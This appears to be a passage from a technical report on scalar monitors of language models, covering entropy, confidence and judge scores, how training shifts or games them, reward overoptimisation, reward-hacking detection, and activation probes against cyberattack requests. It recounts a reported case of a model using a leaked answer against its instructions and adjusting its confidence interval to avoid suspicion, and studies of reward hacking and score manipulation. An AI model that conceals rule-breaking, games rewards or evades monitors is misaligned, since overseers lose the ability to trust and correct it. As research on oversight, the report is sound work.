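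The largest saving was with GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where the strict version used 84.7 percent fewer tokens than 512 full attempts and accuracy rose from 97.1 to 97.9 percent. Across three models and four competitions, the strict version saved 44 to 85 percent of tokens and the lenient version saved 19 to 59 percent. Accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, but on one competition the strict version lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 93.3 to 92.4 percent.

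These savings are relative to a baseline that uses a very large number of tokens. On AIME 2025, the strict version still used about 78 times as many tokens as a single attempt, and a single attempt was right 91.8 percent of the time. Some of the saving comes from stopping when the votes agree, which doesn't require a confidence measure.

Keeping only the attempts in which a model is most confident can remove correct answers if the model is confidently wrong. In a test on completed attempts from another competition, HMMT 2025, Fu and colleagues kept the 10 percent in which the model was most confident over the final 2,048 tokens. Accuracy for GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.9 to 88.9 percent.

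Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, questions whether DeepConf's score measures confidence. Mallappa generated 16 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then measured how well scores separated right from wrong attempts at the same problem. On the harder problems, DeepConf's score had an AUROC of 0.585, while preferring shorter attempts had an AUROC of 0.715. On grade-school problems they were about equal, at 0.625 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of DeepConf's score that length could explain, its AUROCs fell to 0.486 and 0.520, about the same as guessing.

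The lowest window average of confidence in an answer, like the highest entropy, becomes more extreme as the answer gets longer. Averaging doesn't prevent this, because confidence drifts slowly over hundreds or thousands of tokens. Mallappa tested this by comparing the lowest window in the first 2,048 tokens of long attempts with the lowest in the first 6,144. On the harder problems, the lowest window was 0.74 lower in the longer stretch. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which kept the same values but removed the slow drift, the difference was only 0.15.

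Sampling fewer attempts also saved as much compute as stopping them early. With half the full compute, sampling fewer attempts gave 90.0 percent accuracy on the harder problems, and the best early-stopping rule gave 88.4 percent. On the easier problems, all methods were within 0.6 points of one another. The evidence is limited because only 31 of the 200 harder problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, and many attempts were shorter than one window. Fu and colleagues used models with at least 8 billion parameters and more difficult problems, where confidence may provide information that length does not. Until someone repeats the length test on such models and problems, operators should compare DeepConf with a smaller number of ordinary attempts before adopting it.

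### What a number gives away

A scalar monitor can offer some privacy if the scoring happens locally. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could send an outside monitoring service one entropy value per answer without sending any text. An outside judge, however, has to receive the text to score it, and a cascade that defers to an outside model sends that model the full text of the questions that were difficult for the local model. Raw log-probability records are no safer than the text, because they usually list the tokens.

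Even without the text, average entropy can suggest whether a user asked for code or a story, and per-token values also reveal the length of the answer. Someone who has the same model and can guess most of the text may learn much more. Suppose this person knows that a letter follows a standard form and names one of 200 diagnoses. They can insert each diagnosis, compute the perplexity of all 200 versions and look for the one that matches the reported value to several decimals. Rounding the value or reporting only whether it crossed the threshold makes this much harder. A yes-or-no report carries at most one bit of information, but it leaves the monitoring service without scores for recalibrating the threshold.

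## Can a model or an adversary make the numbers look good?

A threshold is useful only while the score behind it keeps its meaning. Training for another purpose can shift the score as a side effect. Training can also reward the score itself, so that the model learns to improve it by whatever means work. A model or an outsider can also manipulate the score deliberately. The evidence for side effects is strong, although most of it comes from small open models trained on mathematics. The evidence on rewarding a score is also strong, because several groups have tried it and found that the score improved while the answers got worse. There is little evidence of deliberate manipulation by a model beyond one incident involving stated confidence, and nothing comparable for entropy.

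### Can training change entropy alone?

Mason and Anand argue that entropy is more trustworthy than text because ordinary training cannot tune it without affecting correctness. A model can learn to sound sure, or to format a citation properly, while inventing the content. Entropy comes from the same computation that picks the words, so Mason and Anand conclude that a model cannot learn to produce wrong tokens with low entropy.

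A small calculation shows that the claim is too strong. Suppose a model's raw scores for three possible next tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with an entropy of 0.83 nats. Doubling the raw scores to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 and lowers the entropy to 0.44 nats. The first token is still the most likely. If training doubled the raw scores at every token position, and the system always chose the most likely token, every answer would stay the same word for word while its entropy fell.

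The claim holds up better for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. If 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 match how often each token comes next, the average penalty is 0.83 with the original raw scores and 0.99 with the doubled ones, so this training would undo the doubling. Later training usually rewards correct or well-liked answers instead. Many methods also penalize moving far from the starting model, but this doesn't require the probabilities to match how often the model is right.

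Doubling every logit would lower entropy on right and wrong answers alike, and a new threshold would repair most of the damage to a monitor. But errors become harder to detect if training brings the entropy of wrong answers closer to that of right ones.

Experiments confirm that entropy and correctness can change independently. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. In the ordinary run, entropy collapsed. In another run, they added a term that rewarded entropy whenever it dropped below its starting level. Entropy then fluctuated around that level, while accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and ended higher than in the ordinary run. Training on fewer problems lowered entropy, yet a model trained on about 600 problems performed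 about as well as one trained on 17,000. Across seven benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training ranged from −0.89 for programming to +0.63 for following instructions.

Training can also lower entropy on prompts that have no right answer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gave models prompts such as "Think of a food". For each of eight prompts, the study collected 50 replies from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and 50 from the version trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained model concentrated on far fewer topics for every prompt.

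Mason and Anand found low entropy on wrong tokens in the invented citations mentioned earlier. Entropy did distinguish answerable questions from ones designed to provoke fabrication, with an AUROC of 0.757 across four models. But they retrained none of the models, so they support their claim about training only with argument. They limit the claim to standard training, and say it is an open question whether adversarial training that rewards a model for confident probabilities on fabricated content could stop entropy from tracking correctness.

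### What ordinary training does to the scores

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes how this alone lowers entropy. Raising the probability of tokens from successful attempts concentrates the distribution on them. The model then tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes, so the next round of training concentrates the distribution further.

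Some of the fall in entropy reflects real improvement. If a model used to choose between two answers 60 to 40 and now gives the right one 95 percent of the time, its entropy drops from 0.67 to 0.20 nats. But entropy can also fall on questions the model hasn't learned to answer. Suppose that, given what the model has learned, three answers have chances of 40, 35 and 25 percent of being right. If it gives each answer that often, it will be right 34.5 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if it always gives the first. A reward for correctness alone therefore favours zero entropy, even though the model will be wrong on 60 percent of such questions. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training of this kind can put most of the probability on single outputs and encourages models to guess when uncertain.

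Researchers had seen a similar effect by 2023 in models trained on human feedback. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of base models roughly matched how often they were right, and further training made the match worse. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same for free-form answers to trivia questions. It compared base and post-trained versions of models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo2 families, using the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. In all three families, the post-trained version was less well calibrated. Olmo2's developers publish a checkpoint from each stage of training, and every stage after the base model made calibration worse.

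Jin and colleagues found signs that reinforcement learning can make a model's probabilities less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This is more serious than poor calibration alone, which can be handled by moving the threshold. Before reinforcement learning, their model gave clearly higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones. Afterwards, both were higher and the gap between them was smaller. Both effects were stronger when the researchers changed the objective to favour low entropy, and weaker when they rewarded entropy.

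The size and even the direction of the shift depend on training settings that the operator of a monitor may never hear about. Jin and colleagues' training method limits how much a single update can raise or lower a token's probability. Raising the upper limit from 0.20 to 0.28 made entropy increase instead of collapse.

The choice of training algorithm also affects stated probabilities. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance events, such as the outcome of an experiment. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that Jin and colleagues also used, made the models highly overconfident, while PPO and RLOO left them well calibrated with the same reward. The study traced the difference to a step in which GRPO divides the rewards for a group of attempts by their standard deviation.

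For example, suppose an event happens 90 percent of the time, the model's predictions are close to 0.9, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A slightly higher prediction gains a little reward when the event happens and loses nine times as much when it doesn't. Since the event happens nine times out of ten, the gains and losses balance, and training doesn't move the prediction on average. Now suppose the algorithm scores a group of predictions against the same outcome and divides by the spread of their rewards. This makes each loss the same size as each gain, so the nine gains outweigh the one loss and training pushes the prediction towards 1.

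Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also report that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident in wrong answers in both mathematics and programming. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that such errors pass filters based on stated confidence.

Developers can train for calibration, but they have to reward it explicitly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model states a confidence q along with its answer, and the reward depends on both. For example, the reward could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared distance between q and that result. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

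p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its real chance of being right, p. It is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty for miscalibration can give a model a higher reward for a wrong answer than for one that may be right. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, given with 50 percent confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. This can happen because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and the proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* covers only bounded penalties. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.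 It also tested rewards designed to favour overconfidence or underconfidence, and the trained models tended to err in the intended direction.

Ma and colleagues argue that the two aims conflict during training, because updates that improve accuracy can harm calibration. This is compatible with the proof, which describes the best possible end point, not how training gets there. Their method trains reasoning and confidence separately. They report that it matches the accuracy of ordinary training and has the best calibration of the methods they compared. All these methods need answers that can be checked during training, so the results may not carry over to open-ended advice or to harm.

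Training that makes a model more honest can also weaken a monitor. Mason and Anand point out that refusals tend to have low entropy, so entropy no longer distinguishes questions the model can answer from those it has learned to decline. In this case, though, the model has already dealt with the problem by declining to answer.

### Rewarding certainty

Several groups have trained models to be certain, hoping to improve them without an answer key. They reason that if a model's confident answers are more often right, raising its confidence should also raise its accuracy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded low entropy and reports better scores on mathematics and science benchmarks across model families and sizes. Some of the largest gains came from mathematics models that scored near zero before this training because they struggled to follow instructions, so they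 may have learned mostly to present their answers properly.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated these two kinds of improvement in *No Free Lunch*. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B to be more certain and counted its answers to about 500 mathematics problems.

| Training step | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 | 67 |
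| 20 | 288 | 289 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

On a benchmark that requires the right format, the score would rise by 28 problems by step 20 and lose nearly all of that gain by step 40. The number of problems the model could solve barely changed at first and then fell by 28. The paper gives the final number of correct answers as 235, but its own breakdown shows that 235 were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues trained models using three measures of certainty as rewards, namely low token entropy, high average log-probability and self-certainty. Self-certainty measures how far the next-token distribution is from one in which every token is equally likely. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training on any of the three reduces entropy. Most base models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, some to below their starting point. A version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics kept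 improving. Instruction-trained models gained little or got worse, which conflicts with *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, where instruction-trained models improved. The two studies used different models and training, and whether a model appears to improve could also depend on the step at which training stops.

The decline may come from less careful reasoning. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction, tend to have high entropy, so a reward for certainty discourages them. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 5.4 to 3.4 percent over 80 steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drop helps at first, because the model stops reconsidering good answers and finishes in time, but hurts later, because the model keeps its first idea.

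Training for longer can destroy a model's ability. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for average self-certainty. Between steps 30 and 80, its accuracy on the test problems fell from 73.4 percent to zero, while its entropy fell from 0.096 to 0.028 nats. A monitor that treated low entropy as a good sign would have recorded its best values when every answer was wrong. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy also fell to zero. These results show that a model can learn to give wrong tokens with low entropy, but they don't show that it could do so and keep its ability.

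Lu, Yang and colleagues use a simplified model to explain how the same reward can first help and then harm. Imagine three possible answers: a common wrong one with a probability of 80 percent, the right one with 19 percent and a rare wrong one with 1 percent. Certainty is lowest for the common wrong answer, higher for the right one and highest for the rare wrong one. Training multiplies the three probabilities by 1, m and m² and rescales them to add up to one, with m growing over time:

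| m | Common wrong answer | Right answer | Rare wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 9 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 55 | 2% | 25% | 73% |

The right answer becomes more likely while it is taking probability from the common wrong one. Eventually the rare wrong answer takes over because it has the highest certainty. An operator who checked at the start would have found an encouraging relation between certainty and accuracy, since the rare wrong answer hardly ever appeared.

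Simple repairs did not prevent the collapse on Qwen3-1.7B. Leaving out a random 40 percent of the attempts delayed it, but accuracy still fell from 72.7 to 15.1 percent. When only the two most certain of every eight attempts were rewarded, accuracy peaked at 75.9 percent and ended at 6.1 percent. Each figure comes from a single run. The researchers' own method did better. It rewards an attempt only if it is more certain than most others at nearly every level, from its most certain tokens to its least certain, and it skips short answers. After one pass through the training problems, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.3 percent accuracy on 12 benchmarks, up from 39.2 percent before training. So a reward based on certainty doesn't always cause a collapse within one pass, but better accuracy doesn't show that certainty still separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

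Models can also become more certain in ways unrelated to the task. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewarded a small model for low entropy, and after a few updates the model repeated a single character whatever the prompt. Training had produced the confident loop described earlier. Adding predictable filler to an answer can also raise the reward. When the reward was total log-probability, which penalises length, answers became much shorter.

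Both kinds of collapse occur in programming. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), one model trained for low token entropy reached 15.8 percent on a programming benchmark at step 20 but ended at 8.3 percent, with answers of around 8,170 tokens and almost no entropy. Other runs ended with much shorter answers and accuracies between 11.7 and 12.8 percent. An operator could catch such extreme collapses by tracking length and repetition and by treating unusually low entropy as suspect. The early decline that Zhang and colleagues found would be harder to notice because the answers still look normal.

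### Judge scores as a target

A reward model is a judge that developers train on people's preferences and then use to train another model. Some of its scores are wrong, and a model trained to raise those scores will learn to exploit some of the errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect using a "gold" reward model, which stood in for people's real preferences, and a proxy, which was an imperfect copy of it. As training against the proxy continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

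A formula describes the gold score in reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from where they began. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score peaks where log d equals α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level where log d equals α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, it peaks at a divergence of 7.4 nats and returns to its starting level at 54.6 nats. For any values of the constants, the divergence at the return is e² (about 7.4) times the divergence at the peak. A developer who monitors only the proxy score cannot tell when the model has passed the peak.

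Two precautions have worked poorly. In the 2022 study, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point raised the proxy score at a given distance from that point, but did not measurably improve the gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that correcting for answer length did not reduce over-optimisation and might make it worse. That study covered methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted them, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of real quality, so over-optimisation occurs even without an explicit reward score.

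Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since derived a law that accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation and held across model sizes and levels of noise in the data. These studies describe the pattern well, but each uses another model as its gold standard. If that model shares a weakness with the proxy, such as a bias toward long answers, the curves will understate the harm.

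The same effect can occur without training. Suppose a service generates 16 answers to each question and releases the one with the highest judge score. On a hard question, all 16 may be wrong. If the judge passes 5 percent of wrong answers and its mistakes are independent, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one of the 16 will pass. A threshold calibrated on single answers would therefore be much too lenient. Aouad and colleagues found that their law also fits this kind of selection.

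It is risky for operators to monitor a model with the same judge that developers trained it against, because the scores of the released answers will reflect how well the training worked on that judge. A different judge helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Developers can't assume it will, since Apollo Research found that models from the same company often misjudge the same cases.

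### Deliberate manipulation

No researchers appear to have shown a model deliberately changing its own token entropy to avoid detection. The backdoored model that lied with ordinary token probabilities is not an example, because it was trained to give false answers, not to disguise its certainty.

There is one reported case of a model adjusting its stated confidence to look plausible. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview system card* describes an earlier version of the model working on an estimation task. Its instructions ruled out reading certain database records that contained the answer. While looking into another problem, the model ran a search that was too broad and returned the answer. It submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from, and widened the confidence interval around it, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

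Anthropic supports this reading with evidence from the model's activations. Nothing unusual was active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. When it chose the interval, features that the researchers associate with avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active. In internal testing, the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it in less than 0.001 percent of interactions. Anthropic did not see this behaviour in the final version.

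The incident shows that a capable model can adjust its stated confidence with an observer in mind, but it isn't an example of a model defeating a scalar monitor. The model made itself look less certain than it was, which would have made a monitor for low confidence more likely to flag the answer. The model's written reasoning revealed the adjustment, and a monitor given only the interval would not have had that reasoning.

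It is unclear whether training makes such behaviour more common. Anthropic took records of misconduct by the trained model, cut them off just before it happened, and had both the base model and the trained model continue them. The trained model cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often than the base model, but deceived or concealed things somewhat less often. The comparison is rough because a base model has no natural way to behave as an agent, and the records may have steered it.

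An outsider who controls part of a model's input can also craft it to shift a score or change where a router sends the request.

### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to keep the monitored score out of training. For a judge, this includes data filtering and model selection as well as the reward, because developers who use the judge to filter training examples or choose among versions of a model also select for answers it overrates, though less strongly. Keeping entropy out of training may be impractical. Mason and Anand recommend entropy partly because no standard training objective optimises it, but Jin and colleagues list several methods that deliberately adjust it, since a model that becomes too certain stops learning. Even a score that plays no part in training can shift as a side effect.

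Operators can keep a second score in reserve to check the main one. If only the main score improves, the improvement may not be real. Tan and colleagues propose a score that could serve this purpose, the average probability that the deployed model's base model assigns to the tokens in the deployed model's answer. Training the deployed model further can't change how the base model scores a given text, but it can lead the deployed model to produce texts to which the base model assigns higher probability.

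The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy. The last column gives the gap after temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number chosen using labelled answers.

| Model and questions | Own probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Own, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 45 | 25 | 5 |
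| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 34 | 11 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Olmo2 7B, TriviaQA | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Olmo2 7B, Natural Questions | 44 | 23 | 7 |

The base model's probabilities were much closer to the truth on TriviaQA but still far off on the harder Natural Questions. Using them requires access to the base model and enough computing power to run it on every answer. Tan and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computing power, which estimates the base model's probabilities from the deployed model's activations. It did nearly as well in most of these cases, but it is less suitable as a reserve because further training can change those activations. Any reserve score also stops being independent once developers start using it to choose models.

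Recalibration after each update can correct a shift in the level of a score. In the earlier example, temperature scaling would reverse the doubling of the raw scores by dividing them by two. It did best or tied for best in every row of the table, but it needed labelled answers. On MMLU, a broad academic test, it reduced the gap for Qwen2.5 only from 26 to 23 points. Recalibration helps only while the score still separates right answers from wrong ones, so after an update operators should measure the AUROC again as well as reset the threshold. Mason and Anand advise recalibrating on examples from the service's own field.

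Manipulating the scores affects random sampling less than any other defence, because no score decides which answers people read. If they read 300 random answers and find no failures, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. But if only one answer in 10,000 is seriously harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10 percent chance of including one. Readers may also fail to recognise a fluent fabrication.

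## When does a scalar monitor add to one that reads?

A scalar monitor can catch bad outputs that a monitor that reads the text misses, though it adds less the more the two flag the same bad outputs. It can also be used to select which outputs the reading monitor checks, and this works better when the two overlap.

Suppose a reader catches 80 percent of bad outputs, a score catches 60 percent, and the operator acts whenever either raises an alarm. If their misses are independent, 8 percent of bad outputs (0.2 × 0.4) escape both, so together they catch 92 percent. If the score catches only outputs that the reader also catches, the total stays at 80 percent.

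Suppose the operator can read only a tenth of the traffic and uses the score to select it. A bad output is caught only if the score selects it and the reader then recognises it. If the two are independent, this happens 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent, of the time, compared with 8 percent when reading a random tenth. If the reader recognises every bad output the score selects, the filter catches 60 percent. For these two monitors, the filter's detection rate and the combined rate always add up to 140 percent, so more overlap in what they catch raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount.

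False alarms make a second opinion harder to justify. Suppose one output in a thousand is bad, the reader wrongly flags 2 percent of acceptable outputs and the score wrongly flags 10 percent. With independent monitors, a million outputs divide as follows:

| Flagged by | Bad outputs | Acceptable outputs | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader and score | 480 | 1,998 | 19% |
| Reader only | 320 | 17,982 | 1.7% |
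| Score only | 120 | 97,902 | 0.12% |
| Neither | 80 | 881,118 | 0.01% |

Acting on the alarms that only the score raises would catch 120 more bad outputs but add 97,902 false alarms. An output that the score flags and the reader clears is hardly more likely to be bad than a random one. The operator could do better by making the reader stricter. If the reader gives graded ratings that follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that produces as many false alarms as the reader and score together would catch about 96 percent of bad outputs, compared with 92 percent for the pair. A useful second monitor therefore needs a low false alarm rate or must be especially good at catching the bad outputs that the reader misses.

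### Can a reader tell knowledge from invention?

Mason and Anand base their case against relying on text alone on two theorems. The first compares a world where the Dr Yamamoto study from their earlier example exists with one where it doesn't. An honest model should state the study's conclusion with a probability of at least 1 − ε in the first world, and decline with at least the same probability in the second. But a model that sees only the question behaves identically in both. With ε = 0.1, it would have to answer at least 90 percent of the time and also decline at least 90 percent of the time. The same contradiction arises for any ε below 0.5.

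A model that retrieves documents can avoid this, because the documents may differ between the worlds. The second theorem, described at the start of the report, shows that training still can't teach such a model to behave differently in the two worlds if its supervisor lacks the resources to check the answers. Adding more supervisors doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on. This last result doesn't cover a judge with few resources that sends the original output to a better one. Mason and Anand verified the core of their proofs by computer, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real models.

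The first theorem requires one unchanged model to be honest in both worlds, which is more than an operator needs. A real model only has to be honest in the world that produced its training text. If the Yamamoto study exists and people have discussed it widely, the model may have learned about it.

Entropy also has no advantage over text under the theorem. If the same model receives the same question in both worlds, its token probabilities and entropy are the same. Entropy can help in practice because a model's probabilities reflect what it learned in training, and a single sampled answer contains only some of that information. Sampling several answers recovers more of it, which is how semantic entropy can work from text alone.

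The second theorem stops applying once the reader has the resources to look things up. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues described earlier, judges checked claims much more accurately when they also saw the source. The check can take less work than the length of the source suggests. In a further test, a judge given only the most relevant 11 percent of the source kept 98 percent of the power it had with all of it. Mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents reduced power by only 2 to 5 percentage points. But these tests supplied the right document, while a reader with a search engine has to find it first, and failing to find a study doesn't prove that nobody wrote it.

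### Mason and Anand's experiment

The experiment used 200 questions. Half had known answers, with 80 about common facts and 20 about facts that sound implausible, such as wombats producing cube-shaped droppings. The other half had no correct answer. These included 25 each about fictional people and papers, fictional historical events, invented citations, and things that are private, impossible or still in the future. Four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered every question, giving 800 answers.

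Without checks, 75.8 percent of the responses were acceptable, meaning the model answered correctly or declined when it should have. The researchers ranked the answers by a score, checked the most suspect 10, 20 or 30 percent, and replaced any fabrications they found with a statement that the system could not answer. The table shows the resulting accuracy. The columns for random and perfect choice follow from the unchecked accuracy, assuming that checking a wrong answer always corrects it.

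| Share checked | Random choice | Answer length | Entropy | Entropy and citation lookup | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% | 85.8% |
| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% | 95.8% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% | 100% |

Entropy was useful for choosing which answers to check. At the smallest budget, about 59 percent of the answers selected by entropy contained an error, compared with an expected 24 percent for random selection. At the largest budget, the selected answers included about 60 percent of all errors. Entropy beat answer length by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points, or 20 to 31 of the 800 answers.

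However, the experiment never compared entropy with a monitor that reads the answers. The paper's "text-guided" judge only counts words, on the theory that fabrications tend to be wordy. Mason and Anand also balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect answers within each category, which made word count less informative. The best combination of text features they tried had an AUROC of at most 0.70.

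Entropy's AUROC of 0.757, mentioned earlier, is for separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not right answers from wrong ones. A reader might recognise many of the unanswerable questions by their type, such as a question about what is in the next room, without checking any facts or token probabilities. Entropy on the same question was also strongly correlated across the four models (rank correlation 0.762). Mason and Anand take this as evidence that entropy reflects properties of the question and not quirks of one model, but we would also expect it if entropy partly identified question types.

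The direction of the effect is also unclear. One of the paper's figures shows higher entropy for fabricated responses, but the caption of another says they have lower entropy. An operator would have to determine the direction on their own traffic before choosing which end of the ranking to check.

In all four models, stated confidence tended to be higher on the outputs a monitor should flag. Treating high confidence as suspect would have given AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.72, close to those of the best text features. But relying on this reversal is risky, because stated confidence worked in the normal direction in the larger reasoning models described earlier.

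The entropy result did extend to bigger models. Mason and Anand tested five more through an online service, including DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, using only the five most likely tokens at each step. AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.88. Agreement between these models was much weaker (correlation 0.36).

### Citations and refusals

In the experiment, real citations had higher entropy than invented ones, so a monitor that flags high entropy would have sent the wrong ones to the checker. This is because a model can invent a reference with little uncertainty by following a familiar pattern, such as a common surname, "et al." and a recent year. Reproducing a real reference requires one particular combination of names, title and year, which the model may remember poorly.

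The remedy tested was to check whether the cited source exists, and to use entropy for all other questions. This raised accuracy over entropy alone by 1.0 and 1.6 points at the 20 and 30 percent budgets, but lowered it by 0.6 points at 10 percent. The gains could only be modest because citation questions made up an eighth of the set. They also came from checking content, so they show a monitor that reads making up for a weakness in a scalar score, not the reverse. The check would still pass a real paper that doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

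Honest refusals have entropy as low as that of well-known facts, so entropy alone doesn't distinguish them, though a reader easily can. This is mostly harmless when an operator uses entropy to choose which outputs to read, since neither correct facts nor justified refusals need to be read. But the filter would also skip refusals of reasonable requests, which matters if the operator wants to find them.

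### A number that beat a reader

The clearest case of a scalar monitor outperforming one that reads is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in training by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. The model's written reasoning sometimes reveals the exploit, but *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which the reasoning looks like an ordinary attempt to solve the problem.

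The TRACE method assumes that a model exploits a loophole when doing so is easier than solving the task. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the reasoning used. For example, with cuts at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent, an honest attempt might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, while a model that has copied a leaked answer might earn 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Averaging each set of rewards roughly approximates the area, giving scores of 0.36 and 0.96. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the average for the same model before training.

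The researchers trained small Qwen and other open models on mathematics and programming tasks with planted loopholes. In one mathematics version, the problem's ID number was the correct answer, and in another, the grader accepted any negative number. One programming version accepted any solution that contained the word "else". They labeled the examples by changing the hint or removing the loophole and checking whether the response still succeeded.

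The readers that judged the written reasoning were Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for programming. Performance was measured by F1, which combines power with the share of alarms that are real and runs from 0 to 1. In one test on a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE came close to 1.0 on mathematics, while the reader levelled off near 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the reader less than 0.1. With the negative-number loophole, a model could reason correctly throughout and add a minus sign at the end, so the written reasoning contained little for the reader to detect.

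Part of this advantage comes from information the reader didn't have. TRACE uses the flawed reward itself and reruns the model many times, while the reader judges a single finished text. Wang and colleagues also found that the 72-billion-parameter reader could catch cheating when the hint required several steps of calculation, because the model then had to write those steps down. TRACE is therefore better at detecting shortcuts so simple that the model can take them without writing them down. The comparison doesn't show how TRACE would perform against a frontier reader from late 2026.

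TRACE can give honest answers high scores. If a model can solve a problem without much reasoning, an honest answer earns its reward early. A model that keeps writing long after it has found the answer also gets an inflated score. The researchers expect that penalising high TRACE scores in training would teach the model to cheat only after completing its full reasoning, but they didn't test this.

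The method requires a reward function, which is often missing outside training. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the reward with the model's own final answer. They cut the reasoning every 30 tokens, sample five quick answers at each cut, and note the first point where at least four match the final answer. They tested this on 50 grade-school problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, once normally and once with the answer in the prompt as a hint. The model typically settled on its answer after 73 percent of the reasoning without the hint and after 3 percent with it. This measure distinguished hinted from normal attempts with an AUROC of 0.878, or 0.931 on problems where both attempts were correct.

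This test is small and artificial. Anyone who read the prompt would have seen the hint, and Shen and colleagues didn't compare their score with a reader. An early answer may also mean that the problem was easy. Checking 300 tokens of reasoning requires about 50 extra answers, which rules out most live use, but the method could help an auditor decide which records to read.

### Do probes and readers miss different cases?

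For harmful requests, the best evidence that a scalar monitor can add to one that reads comes from activation probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise users' requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared the probes with Gemini models that read the same requests. The table shows the share of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Flash and the selected probe missed.

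| Type of attack | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Missed by probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short request | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Request hidden in a very long prompt | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Conversation that gradually becomes malicious | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Requests disguised in a story | 20.7% | 42.5% |

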